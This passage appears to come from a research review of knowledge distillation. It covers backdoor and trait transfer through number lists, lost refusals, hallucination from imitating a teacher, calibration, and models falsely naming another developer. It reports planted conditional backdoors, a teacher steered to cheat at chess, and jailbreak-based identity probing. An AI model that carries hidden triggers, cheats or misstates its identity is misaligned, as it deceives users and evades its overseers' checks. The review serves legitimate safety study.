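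The student may have inherited skill with the test's multiple-choice format rather than knowledge of science, because the test-trained teacher had practiced that exact format and the ordinary teacher had not. The researchers ran this control on only one student and trained most models only once. The Gemma students' ARC-Challenge scores hardly changed, perhaps because they were already high.

### Conditional traits with more data

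Mansurov and colleagues used only 3,000 examples per channel, so they could have missed a weak signal. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used far more examples in *Beyond Owls*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B teachers to answer in French if the prompt included a female name and in English otherwise. The teachers then continued lists of numbers, and students that started from the same original model learned from these continuations.

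After training on the teachers' probabilities for 90,000 number lists, the students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name and on none of the others. The rate varied from 15.0% to 38.8% between runs. In a separate run, a student trained only on a teacher's text gave its first French answers after about 3.4 million examples. Its rate peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%.

A dataset without the relevant prompts therefore weakens the signal but doesn't always remove it. In the toy example, the loss doesn't favor student A or B, but when teacher and student share their starting weights, copying the teacher on one kind of prompt can also make the student more like the teacher on others, as in subliminal learning.

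The effect was fragile, though. When Dubiński and colleagues trained small sets of added weights instead of the whole model, the effect appeared if they put these weights only in the attention layers. When they put added weights of the same rank throughout the model, the French rate never exceeded 1.0%.

A broader trait passed more easily in the same study. The study steered Qwen3.6-27B to cheat at chess and trained students on its probabilities for 100,000 number lists. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The comparison with the French backdoor is loose, because the models and training setups also differed.

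### Does this explain missing refusals?

Ordinary refusal also depends on the prompt, but it differs from a planted refusal in ways that could help it pass to the student. Harmful and borderline requests are much more common than a secret cue. Safety training may also change a teacher's ordinary answers, for example by adding warnings. Many students can already refuse before distillation. The results for planted refusals are therefore only indirect evidence about ordinary ones.

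R1's censorship is the most natural example, since no experimenter planted it. It hardly passed to students trained on DeepSeek's mathematics and code, but it passed readily to another student when Naseh and colleagues added a few censored answers to the training data. The missing-prompts explanation predicts this result, although the students and the rest of their training data also differed.

*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* shows that a general shift away from refusing can pass to students through harmless answers. Students became less safe after learning from teachers with weakened refusal, even though the teachers answered only harmless prompts. The researchers weakened refusal by shifting the teacher's activations on every prompt, much as a steering vector does, which turned the loss of a conditional behavior into a broad trait. The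 result therefore doesn't show that a working refusal can pass to a student that lacks one.

Askin and colleagues trained students to give harmful responses, then distilled them from well-behaved teachers using harmless prompts. This brought the students back close to their original level of safety. The students had received safety training before the harmful training, so distillation may have restored old behavior instead of teaching something new.

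*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* reports that logit distillation from a safe teacher barely protected the ordinary refusals of instruction-tuned students trained on harmless Dolly prompts, even though the teacher's probabilities had carried planted refusals. On SORRY-Bench, the attack success rate of Gemma-2-2B rose from 16.0% to 51.4% after distillation, compared with 53.2% after training on Dolly's reference answers without a teacher.

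This is weak evidence about transfer, however, because the teacher may have already lost most of its tendency to refuse. The researchers appear to have fine-tuned the teachers on Dolly first, and in a separate test, such fine-tuning raised the 9B Gemma model's rate from 12.1% to 46.4%. Half of the student's loss also came from the reference answers rather than the teacher.

The same study suggests that a prompt's format matters as well as its content. Chat models normally receive prompts with special markers that show who is speaking. When the researchers left out these markers during distillation but used them in testing, Gemma's rate rose only to 19.2%. Apparently, only part of what the student learned in one format carried over to the other.

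Including safety prompts in distillation can help the student keep the teacher's safety. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher that had learned safety during pretraining and a student, SmolLM2-1.7B, that had only ordinary pretraining. The student was trained on safety prompts with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the training responses. After later fine-tuning on school mathematics, its attack success rate was 5.2%, compared with 14.2% for a version trained without the teacher. Both versions also trained on conventional safety data, so the teacher made refusal more durable but didn't create it alone. When the teacher wrote the responses instead, the rate was 15.5%, so the safety prompts were not enough by themselves.

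Students can become less safe even when they are trained on safety prompts, as o1-mini's students did in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. The paper partly attributes this to ambiguous borderline examples, and removing them lowered the jailbreak success rate for two models. A lack of safety prompts therefore can't explain every lost refusal.

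None of these experiments directly tests whether ordinary refusal fails to transfer because the relevant prompts are missing. A direct test could take two versions of one teacher, from before and after its refusal training, and distill each into a student that has only been pretrained, using the same harmless prompts. If the two students then refused harmful requests equally rarely, the missing prompts would be the likely reason. Adding harmful prompts to both datasets should then make only the student of the refusal-trained teacher refuse.

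## Does imitating a teacher that knows more make a student hallucinate?

A student can learn to hallucinate, or present false information as fact, even when all of its teacher's answers are correct. If the student lacks the knowledge behind an answer, training on that answer may teach it to state things it has no grounds for.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a talk at UC Berkeley in April 2023. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he described a pretrained model as holding a kind of graph of facts, which fine-tuning teaches it to use. Suppose a training example pairs a question about the genre of *Star Wars* with the answer "Sci-Fi". A model that already has this fact learns to answer from the facts it has. But if the question is about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the model has never encountered "Solo", it learns to answer without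 having the fact. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more often.

Leo Gao described the problem in 2021 in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*. When a demonstrator acts on information the model lacks, the model can imitate the demonstrator only by guessing the missing information and acting as if the guess were certain.

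Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, explained why the effect could spread beyond the training questions. Memorizing an unfamiliar answer does little harm, but a model that generalizes from it learns to make up answers. Goldberg also described the reverse error, in which a student that copies "I don't know" from its teacher may learn to withhold facts that it knows and the teacher doesn't.

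Here is an example with invented numbers. A teacher and a student face 1,000 new factual questions. The teacher answers the 800 it knows, all correctly, and says "I don't know" to the other 200. The student knows 500 of the answers:

| | Student knows | Student doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher answers | 450 | 350 |
| Teacher says "I don't know" | 50 | 150 |

An honest student would answer the 500 questions it can answer correctly and decline the other 500. If it instead learns to answer whenever its teacher would, it answers 800, getting 450 right and, if all its guesses are wrong, 350 wrong. It also declines 50 questions it could have answered correctly. Only 56% of its answers are then right, so if it copies its teacher's stated confidence of 95%, it has a calibration gap of 39 points. Checking the teacher's answers for mistakes would not help, because they are all correct.

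### ChatGPT's tone without its knowledge

A month after Schulman's talk, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, published a test of students trained on ChatGPT's output. The students started from LLaMA models that had only been pretrained. One dataset held ChatGPT's responses to a wide range of requests, mostly from conversations that users had shared online. A second held about 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. The table shows accuracy on that test, where ChatGPT itself scored 31%:

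| Training data | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17% | 20% |
| Broad conversations | 10% | 15% |
| Short factual questions | 22% | 27% |

After training on the broad data, both students scored lower on knowledge than their teacher and their own starting models. Human raters largely missed this, and in blind comparisons they judged about 70% of the best student's responses to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The students had learned to sound right. GPT-4 rated 57% of LLaMA's outputs as authoritative in tone before training and 98% after, the same share as for ChatGPT.

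The students also produced less toxic text, because they had learned to decline some requests as ChatGPT does. Imitation therefore gave them the teacher's style and some of its safety, but little of its factual knowledge.

The drop in accuracy fits Schulman's prediction but doesn't confirm it. The test accepts only exact matches with a reference answer, which disadvantages a student trained on chatty responses. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a mismatch of this kind. The test also scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so the drop doesn't show whether the students guessed more.

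### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Two studies from 2024 tested the proposed mechanism more directly. Neither used a teacher model, so their results are about fine-tuning in general.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first tested which facts PaLM 2-S, a Google model that had only been pretrained, could recall. They collected 170 answers to each question and classed a fact as unknown if none was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

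When the training data contained only facts unknown to the model, accuracy on new questions fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes through the data. Accuracy on facts the model had known well also fell, from 95.6% to 55.8%. A model trained on facts it partly knew declined only from 43.6% to 43.2% over the same period.

Gekhman and colleagues summarized their runs with a linear formula:

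$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned to answer, each as a share of the whole dataset. If half the data is unknown facts and the model learns all of them, $u$ is 0.5 and accuracy drops by about 4.2 points. In the actual run with such a dataset, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. Accuracy fell less on questions about other kinds of facts, where the coefficient on $u$ was −3.0 instead of −8.3.

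Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, investigated how a model responds when it doesn't know the answer. They proposed that a model can't easily learn the right answer to each unfamiliar training question, but can still reduce its loss by learning what such answers usually look like. Under this hypothesis, it later gives that typical answer, a "blind guess", to other unfamiliar questions.

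To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions and arranged the data so that the correct answer to unfamiliar questions was always B or C. On new questions, the model came closer to splitting its answers evenly between B and C as the subject became less familiar. Its guesses were spread over all four letters when the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were too.

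They also trained three versions of the model on trivia questions:

- With correct answers throughout, the model gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions, it declined more often as questions became less familiar.
- With the same number of "I don't know" answers assigned at random, it declined about equally often whether or not a question was familiar.

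Random assignment resembles learning from a teacher whose knowledge gaps are unrelated to the student's. The result supports Goldberg's warning that a student of such a teacher would withhold facts it knows.

### Can't the student just learn the facts?

Readers of Goldberg's post objected that it assumes a model's knowledge is fixed, although fine-tuning can change all its weights. After training on the Han Solo question, a model should be more likely to answer "Solo" the next time, which is what the developer wants.

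Gekhman and colleagues' results partly support this objection. Their model learned every unknown fact in the training data within 50 passes. But it learned them much more slowly than known facts, and learning them made it worse at other questions. It also didn't get better at unknown facts outside the training data, where its accuracy never exceeded 3.2%.

A student can therefore learn a new fact if it appears often enough in the training data, which helps when users later ask about that fact. Picking up a teacher's knowledge in general would take far more data. Gudibande and colleagues estimate that their dataset was roughly a thousandth the size of the pretraining data, and argue that a student would need much closer to the full amount. Training on their 6,000 factual questions did raise accuracy, but the test used different questions, so the students had probably learned to make better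 use of facts they already held.

In OpenAI's InstructGPT study, supervised fine-tuning reduced hallucination. But the study counted invented details in tasks such as summarization, where the prompt contains the facts, so it is weak evidence about questions that a model must answer from memory.

The harm from unknown facts also depends on the number of passes over the training data. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones, and until then the unknown facts did no measurable harm. DeepSeek trained its R1 students for only two or three passes, so training may have stopped before this kind of harm began, although the datasets differ too much for a direct comparison.

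### Hallucination in students of reasoning models

The cleanest distillation test of this argument would vary only what the teacher knows. Gekhman and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned a model on text from either a pretrained model or a version of it that could look up documents. The student trained on text from the version that could look up documents was less factual.

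Evidence on reasoning models is less direct. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared four of DeepSeek's R1 students with their starting models. They used SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult factual questions, and TriviaQA, which is easier. Only the 70B student had an instruction-tuned starting model:

| Student | SimpleQA before | SimpleQA after | TriviaQA before | TriviaQA after |
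|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B (Llama) | 7.2% | 3.9% | 63.2% | 47.2% |
| 14B (Qwen) | 5.1% | 5.2% | 64.3% | 58.6% |
| 32B (Qwen) | 9.7% | 7.4% | 64.1% | 63.0% |
| 70B (Llama) | 21.9% | 16.9% | 74.1% | 75.2% |

R1 scored 28.5% and 79.0% on the two tests, so all four students learned from a teacher with more knowledge than they had. Each student's average accuracy fell, by 9.6 points for the 8B student and by 1.7 to 2.8 points for the others.

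A knowledge gap is only one possible cause. DeepSeek's data was mostly mathematics and code, which contain few of the kinds of facts these tests cover. Some errors also came from the reasoning. In one R1 student, 17.9% of wrong TriviaQA answers followed a trace that kept repeating the same flawed idea, sometimes until the model reached its length limit. The scores also measure only accuracy, so a student that declined more questions would score lower even if it hallucinated less.

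Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, found higher hallucination rates in R1 students on three other tests. But they compared the students with instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, while the students had started from pretrained ones. Their result suggests that an R1 student is less reliable than an ordinary chat model of the same size, but not that distillation caused the difference.

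The students may also have inherited the problem from their teacher, R1, although R1 beat its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, on both of Yao and colleagues' tests. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that in longer answers, R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, hallucinated more than their non-reasoning counterparts on all six benchmarks, and their share of correct claims was more than ten points lower on average. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models with questions about things that don't exist, also found more hallucination in reasoning models, though allowing a model to reason more did not raise the rate.

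Distilled reasoning models can decline to answer, but they rarely did so in the earlier test with unanswerable questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) examined the effect of longer reasoning on the 14B R1 student. When longer reasoning removed a hallucination, the student usually declined to answer rather than giving the right answer.

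### Do students copy the teacher's confidence?

Yao and colleagues also measured calibration on TriviaQA. They sampled ten answers per question and used the share that agreed with the most common answer as the model's confidence. The 14B R1 student had an expected calibration error of 0.127, compared with 0.112 for its starting model. The increase is small, and they tested only one R1 student. Qwen3-14B, which they also class as a distilled model, had a larger increase, from 0.110 to 0.183.

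A student's tone can change much more than this. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) had a judge model rate how decisive each step of a reasoning trace sounded, from 0 to 1. They compared these ratings with the reasoning model's internal confidence, which they estimated in several ways, including from its token probabilities.

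They applied this to two instruction-tuned models before and after other researchers trained them on R1's reasoning traces. On graduate-level questions, decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.96 to 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B. Token-based confidence rose from 0.74 to 0.79 for Llama and fell only from 0.91 to 0.82 for Qwen. The students picked up the hesitations and self-corrections typical of reasoning traces without becoming correspondingly less confident.

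Together with the ChatGPT results, this suggests that students copy the tone of their training text. ChatGPT's polished answers made LLaMA sound authoritative, and R1's traces made Llama and Qwen sound hesitant. In both cases, tone became a worse guide to how much a user should trust the answer.

The copying isn't exact. DeepSeek's 8B student from May 2025 sounded more decisive than R1 on both test sets Gani and colleagues used to compare them, although R1 was more accurate. On Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very hard expert questions, the student's average decisiveness was 0.68, but it got only 6.3% of the answers right. Its decisiveness still matched its token probabilities better than that of Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model that Gani and colleagues describe as built on the same pretrained model, so distillation may have made its tone more honest in that respect.

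### Matching the data to what the student knows

If unfamiliar facts cause hallucination, a developer can remove those facts from the training data. When Gekhman and colleagues did this, the model was just as accurate at the best stopping point and lost very little accuracy with longer training. Stopping early gave much the same protection without filtering. They add that Meta applied this idea to Llama 3 by choosing instruction-tuning examples that fit what the model had learned in pretraining.

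Ordinary distillation data is harder to filter than short answers that each contain one fact, because a long response or reasoning trace can contain dozens of facts to check, and the student may know only some of them.

Another option is to keep the unfamiliar questions but replace the answers with "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues tried this on a dataset in which half the facts were unknown. Their results at the best stopping point work out as follows for every 100 test questions:

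| Training answer for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |

Relabeling removed about 35 wrong answers but also about 7 right ones. That is worthwhile for many uses, but the labels must reflect what the student knows. Kang and colleagues' results with random labels show what happens when they don't, and a teacher's own "I don't know" answers could have the same effect.

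### On-policy training and rewards

On-policy distillation can still have this problem because, although the student writes its own answers, the teacher scores them using knowledge the student may lack. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied an extreme case in which the teacher and student are the same model, but the teacher also sees extra information, such as a correct solution. The student must solve each problem without that information and state how confident it is. The teacher has good reason to be certain when it can see the solution, and training pushes the student toward the same certainty.

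Their remedy replaces the stated confidence with the student's own success rate. The student attempts each problem several times, and if three of eight attempts succeed, the training target becomes 0.375. The rest of the answer still follows the teacher. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Task | Training | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | None | 31.0% | 89.7% | 0.587 |
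| | On-policy | 49.1% | 97.2% | 0.486 |
| | On-policy, own success rate | 50.0% | 38.2% | 0.266 |
| Tool use | None | 64.7% | 97.1% | 0.324 |
| | On-policy | 67.6% | 99.6% | 0.321 |
| | On-policy, own success rate | 70.6% | 69.9% | 0.228 |

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, standard on-policy distillation pushed the student's confidence toward 100%, but accuracy rose by more, so the gap between the two narrowed on both tasks. This conflicts with their conclusion that the method makes overconfidence worse. The clearer harm was on tool use, where the student became almost equally certain of its right and wrong answers. A correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one in only 8.5% of comparisons, down from 39.6%.

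Training on the student's own success rate reduced calibration error without lowering accuracy, though some error remained. On tool use, average confidence almost equaled accuracy, but the remaining error of 0.228 means the student was still too sure of some answers and not sure enough of others. The method works best where a program can check each attempt, which is rarely possible for open-ended questions.

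Reinforcement learning can teach a student when to abstain by setting what a wrong answer costs. In one of Kang and colleagues' experiments, a correct answer earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 3 and "I don't know" scored 0. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 60%, so the model does better to decline when $p$ is lower. When "I don't know" also lost 3 points, guessing was never worse than declining. On unfamiliar questions, the trained models increasingly declined under the first scheme and guessed under the second. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that much post-training resembles the second scheme, because it penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

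Such rewards work only if the student sometimes abstains. Goldberg notes that a reward can't reinforce "I don't know" if the model never writes it, and suggests starting with supervised examples of it. A student trained by a teacher that nearly always answers could need this step.

Rewards for calibration can also reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested RLCR, a method that rewards both correct answers and well-calibrated confidence. On science questions, Qwen3-8B trained with RLCR had a calibration error of 0.143 and an accuracy of 65.8%. With a different form of on-policy distillation, combined with the student's own success rate, its error was 0.141 and its accuracy was 80.3%. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct was slightly better calibrated with RLCR (0.229 compared with 0.241) but less accurate (53.4% compared with 64.0%).

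## Why do some models say they are another developer's assistant?

A student can learn false statements about itself from its training data, just as it can about the world. A language model has no built-in record of its name or developer, so it has to get them from its training or its system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. If neither supplies the right name, the model gives whichever name its training made most likely.

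### Three cases

DeepSeek-V3 became the best-known example within days of its release in December 2024. When a user asked "What model are you?", it replied "ChatGPT, based on the GPT-4 architecture," according to Neowin's *DeepSeek V3 has a problem it keeps claiming to be ChatGPT*. The AI researcher Lucas Beyer sampled eight answers, and the model claimed to be ChatGPT in five. TechCrunch's *Why DeepSeek’s new AI model thinks it’s ChatGPT* adds that when asked about DeepSeek's API, the model gave instructions for OpenAI's.

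Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, often claims to be Anthropic's Claude. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a survey on the forum LessWrong, tested 102 models with 56 short messages each, in English and Chinese, without a system prompt. Kimi K2.5 claimed to be a different model 39% of the time, in one case after the user wrote only "hi".

Claude has made the same kind of mistake. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, 2026, and within hours users were asking it "你是什么模型?" ("What model are you?"). It answered some of them that it was Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?* (Gjorgjievski, 2026) reports that the answer varied, with other users getting DeepSeek or the correct name.

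For a broader picture, ZenMux's *Data Explorer* covers 48 models that the company, which routes requests to many developers' models, asked who they were in ten languages. Of the 50,700 answers, 84.5% were right and 8.2% named another developer. The rest gave no name or refused. These models stand out:

| Model | Right, all languages | Right, English | Right, simplified Chinese | Right, French | Most common wrong developer |
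|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.4% | 3.0% | 47.0% | 4.0% | OpenAI (77.1%) |
| LongCat 2.5 (Meituan) | 9.8% | 6.0% | 55.0% | 6.0% | Anthropic (41.2%) |
| Hy3 (Tencent) | 32.2% | 59.1% | 98.2% | 0.9% | Anthropic (29.2%) |
| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 64.2% | 80.0% | 94.5% | 29.1% | Google (25.0%) |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 94.3% | 94.0% | 87.0% | 96.0% | Anthropic (3.9%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.5% | 100.0% | 67.3% | 100.0% | DeepSeek (2.6%) |

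The four Chinese models at the top did best in simplified Chinese, while Opus 4.8 did worst in it. When Opus 4.8 named the wrong developer in this test, it usually named DeepSeek and never Alibaba.

### Direct and indirect questions

*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of false identity claims by models. It tested 27 models with 77 questions about names, developers and affiliations, and stopped testing a model after its first false claim. Seven models (26%) made a false claim. *Who do LLMs self identify as*, a later LessWrong survey of 190 models, found that about 60% gave a false name at least once.

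The difference doesn't show that the problem has become more common, because the share of affected models depends heavily on how many questions the testers ask. The later survey collected 320 answers per model, and the median model gave a false name in less than 1% of them. A model that errs in 0.5% of its answers has a 32% chance of giving at least one false name in 77 answers and an 80% chance in 320. Error rates are therefore easier to compare than shares of affected models.

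Models make many more false claims about their identity when the question is indirect. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) hid the identity question in stories, puzzles and images, and followed up to three times if a model avoided answering. MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a false identity in 82% of conversations, while GPT-5.4-Nano almost never did. Kimi K2.6 did so in 11% of conversations, although it named the right developer in 99.7% of its answers to ZenMux. Its training seems to have covered the plain question better than the disguised ones. Role-play may also explain some of the gap, because a story can lead a model to speak as someone else.

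Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, went further and used jailbreaks. Their program starts with 50 questions about a model's developer, wraps them in jailbreak prompts, and keeps rewriting the prompts that work. A judge model compares each answer with a list of facts about the tested model. The test has three scores:

- The loose score counts any contradiction of the facts.
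- The strict score counts only claims to be another known model or company.
- The hard score also requires that the prompt contain no identity-related words, so that it can't have suggested the answer.

DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.34, 0.25 and 0.07. The drop to 0.07 suggests that many of its false claims followed prompts that already mentioned an identity. GLM-4-Plus and Qwen-Max also gave many suspicious answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave almost none.

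### Where the wrong name comes from

The most discussed explanation is that the developer trained the model on another assistant's answers, some of which contain phrases such as "I'm Claude, made by Anthropic". Suppose, for illustration, that a student's training data contains 100 self-introductions, 90 with the name Claude and 10 with the student's own. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match these shares, so it learns to call itself Claude about 90% of the time. Adding 800 introductions with the right name lowers the share to 90 in 900, or 10%. Deleting the 90 false ones instead removes this source of the error, even though the student still trains on the rest of Claude's answers.

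Moonshot's Kimi models fit this explanation well. In *Who do LLMs self identify as*, when K2.5 and two other Kimi models gave a false name, it was Claude 95% to 100% of the time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Moonshot collected Claude's answers for training. Its figures for Moonshot cover May to July 2026, months after K2.5 appeared, but in February Anthropic had already accused the company of distilling Claude.

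Another possible source is chatbot text on the web, which developers collect for pretraining. iFlytek, a Chinese company, gave this explanation when its Spark model sent a user to OpenAI's developer pages. Lee and colleagues found that false identities are common in models that have only been pretrained. The strict score was 0.211 for the pretrained Qwen2.5-72B and 0.000 for its instruction-tuned version. For Llama 3.1 70B, the scores were 0.288 and 0.082. The false names were present before instruction tuning, which mostly suppressed them. But pretraining data can also include answers that a developer deliberately generated with another model, so finding false names before instruction tuning doesn't rule out distillation.

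Gjorgjievski considers web data the most likely cause for Opus 4.8, because Qwen's outputs and self-introductions are common on Chinese websites. This would explain why the errors occurred mainly in Chinese. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward* reports that Anthropic trained the model partly on text generated by other models but doesn't name those models, so public information doesn't establish the cause.

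A model may also lack its own name because its developer never trained it to give that name or left the name out of the system prompt. On January 29, 2026, Moonshot removed the default system prompt from *Kimi K2.5* (2026) because it "might cause confusion to users", according to the model's documentation. If that prompt named the model, removing it left training as the only source of a name. A missing name can't explain which false name the model gives, though. Kimi's false name was nearly always Claude, while a model called Perceptron Mk1 gave false names in 88% of its answers, spread across more than a dozen identities.

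Finally, the answer may come from the other model. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some users' requests to Claude, in which case "I'm Claude" would have been true. Some users suspected resellers of selling Qwen as Opus 4.8, but one user was also told "Qwen" through Anthropic's official API, and *Who do LLMs self identify as* found similar error rates through that API, the routing service OpenRouter and Amazon's cloud. Rerouting to Claude also can't explain why DeepSeek V4.1 Flash names OpenAI as its developer. For models with public weights, anyone can rule out rerouting by running the model on their own hardware.

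A product can also run on another developer's weights. Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot's confirmation that the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, with permission. If such a product gave a false name, it might have inherited the name from its starting model, in which case we couldn't use the name to infer anything about the data that the product's developer added.

### Do similar answers reveal the teacher?

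Because the name a model gives for itself is easy to change, researchers have also compared how models write. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4o and several other models the same prompts, then had a judge model rate from 1 to 5 how similar each model's answers were to GPT-4o's in style, logic and content. Qwen-Max scored 4.17, DeepSeek-V3 4.10 and Llama 3.1 70B 3.63. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, only slightly higher than Qwen-Max.

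DeepSeek's R1 students are a useful check on this test because their teacher is known. On mathematics problems, the 70B student scored 3.78 for similarity to R1 and 3.76 for similarity to OpenAI's o1-preview, so the test barely distinguished the student's teacher from another reasoning model. R1 scored 4.68 against o1-preview, higher than any of the six students scored against R1. R1 may have learned from OpenAI's models, or two capable models may solve problems in similar ways. The score is consistent with either explanation, and the students' results show that a distilled model doesn't always score high against its teacher.

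Li and colleagues drew the opposite kind of conclusion from a cruder measure. They had models answer the same questions, calculated what share of the words belonged to each part of speech, and measured the distance between two models:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2}$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the two models' shares for part of speech $i$. If one model writes 30% nouns, 20% verbs and 50% other words, and another writes 27%, 24% and 49%, the distance is √(9 + 16 + 1), or about 5.1 percentage points.

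Different versions of the same model were close together, while models with false identities were far from the models they claimed to be. Li and colleagues concluded that the false claims were hallucinations rather than signs of copying. Their result is evidence against a company selling another model under a new name, but it doesn't rule out training on the other model's text, because a student can learn a self-introduction from a small part of its data and write differently everywhere else.

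Newer models are much better at recognizing style. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the developer behind AI-written stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but no model tested exceeded 35% for the other eight developers. The models usually attributed Kimi K3's texts to Claude and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 texts to GPT, perhaps because of distillation. A later Kimi model, K3.1 Pro, always identified its own developer correctly in ZenMux's test. Apparently, a model's style can still resemble that of another developer's models after it has stopped naming that developer as its own.

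### What a false name proves

A model giving a false name is weak evidence of deliberate distillation. The name may not have come from the other model's text, and even if it did, the developer may have picked up that text from the web rather than collected it on purpose. If a model keeps giving the same false name, as Kimi did, the name is more likely to have come from the other model's text, but this does little to show that the developer collected that text on purpose.

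Gjorgjievski argues that a real sign of distillation would probably appear the same way every time, so Opus 4.8's changing answers are evidence against distillation. That seems too strong, because the student in the invented example, which learned to say "Claude" 10% of the time, would also give changing answers even though its errors come entirely from distillation.

A correct name is even weaker evidence that no distillation took place. Microsoft designed Phi-4 to learn from GPT's outputs, but most of its answers in Lee and colleagues' jailbreak test named Microsoft, or both Microsoft and OpenAI, as its developer. Lee and colleagues infer that Microsoft had carefully chosen Phi-4's identity data. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude's transcripts to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but Qwen3.7-Max named the right developer in all 1,100 of its answers to ZenMux.

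Lee and colleagues also interpret the higher scores of pretrained models as a sign of more distillation. But an instruction-tuned model has been through all the training of the pretrained model it started from, so its lower score can only mean that later training covered up the names, not that it learned less from other models. Documented training data or records of who collected a model's answers would be much better evidence of distillation.

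### Trust and correction

Giving a false name is a failure of honesty even if it does no further harm. It can also mislead users about whose service handles their data, or send a programmer to the wrong company's documentation, as DeepSeek-V3 did.

Li and colleagues asked 208 users which tasks they would still use a model for after it made various errors. The number of tasks fell by 36.4% if the model gave a false name and by 35.5% if it named the wrong creator. It fell by only 13.7% if the model answered that 3.11 was greater than 3.8. When asked about the cause, 29.8% suspected that the developer had copied another model. The scenarios were hypothetical, so people might react less strongly in practice.

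Developers can correct the problem by putting the right name in the system prompt, removing other models' introductions from the training data, or adding examples with the right name. Spark, for instance, now answers every identity question by introducing itself as an iFlytek product, in the same words each time. In Krishna and Jain's indirect test, the rate of false claims fell from 61% to 11% between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and from 74% to 14% between Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suggest, but could not confirm, that the developers had strengthened identity training.

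Such training probably has to cover several languages, given Hy3's results in Chinese and French. Developers also need to repeat the test for every release. DeepSeek V4 Flash named the right developer in 96.6% of its answers to ZenMux, but V4.1 Flash did so in only 8.4%.

A model that hasn't learned its name doesn't necessarily claim to be another developer's assistant. Three models from the developer inclusionAI gave no name or refused to answer 70.2% of the time, but almost never claimed to come from another company.

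## Is the teacher, the starting model or the data to blame for an unsafe student?

A student can be unsafe because of its teacher, its starting model, or the prompts and answers it trained on. Comparing two released models can't show which of these is the cause, because too much differs between them. For example, refusal often depends on the first sentence of the trace in R1-Distill-Llama-8B but develops gradually in GPT-OSS-20B. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest distillation as one possible reason, but the two models also differ in developer, starting model, size, training prompts and safety training. Developers also filter their data differently and rarely publish what they removed.

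DeepSeek's six R1 students are easier to compare because they share a teacher and a dataset, but their starting models differ in size and developer, and only one had been instruction-tuned.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

A better experiment would use a factorial design, training a student for every combination of teacher, starting model and prompts. The table shows invented attack success rates for two teachers, two starting models and two sets of prompts. Both starting models are instruction-tuned and have a rate of 10% before distillation.

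| Starting model | Prompts | Own answers (control) | Cautious teacher | Permissive teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
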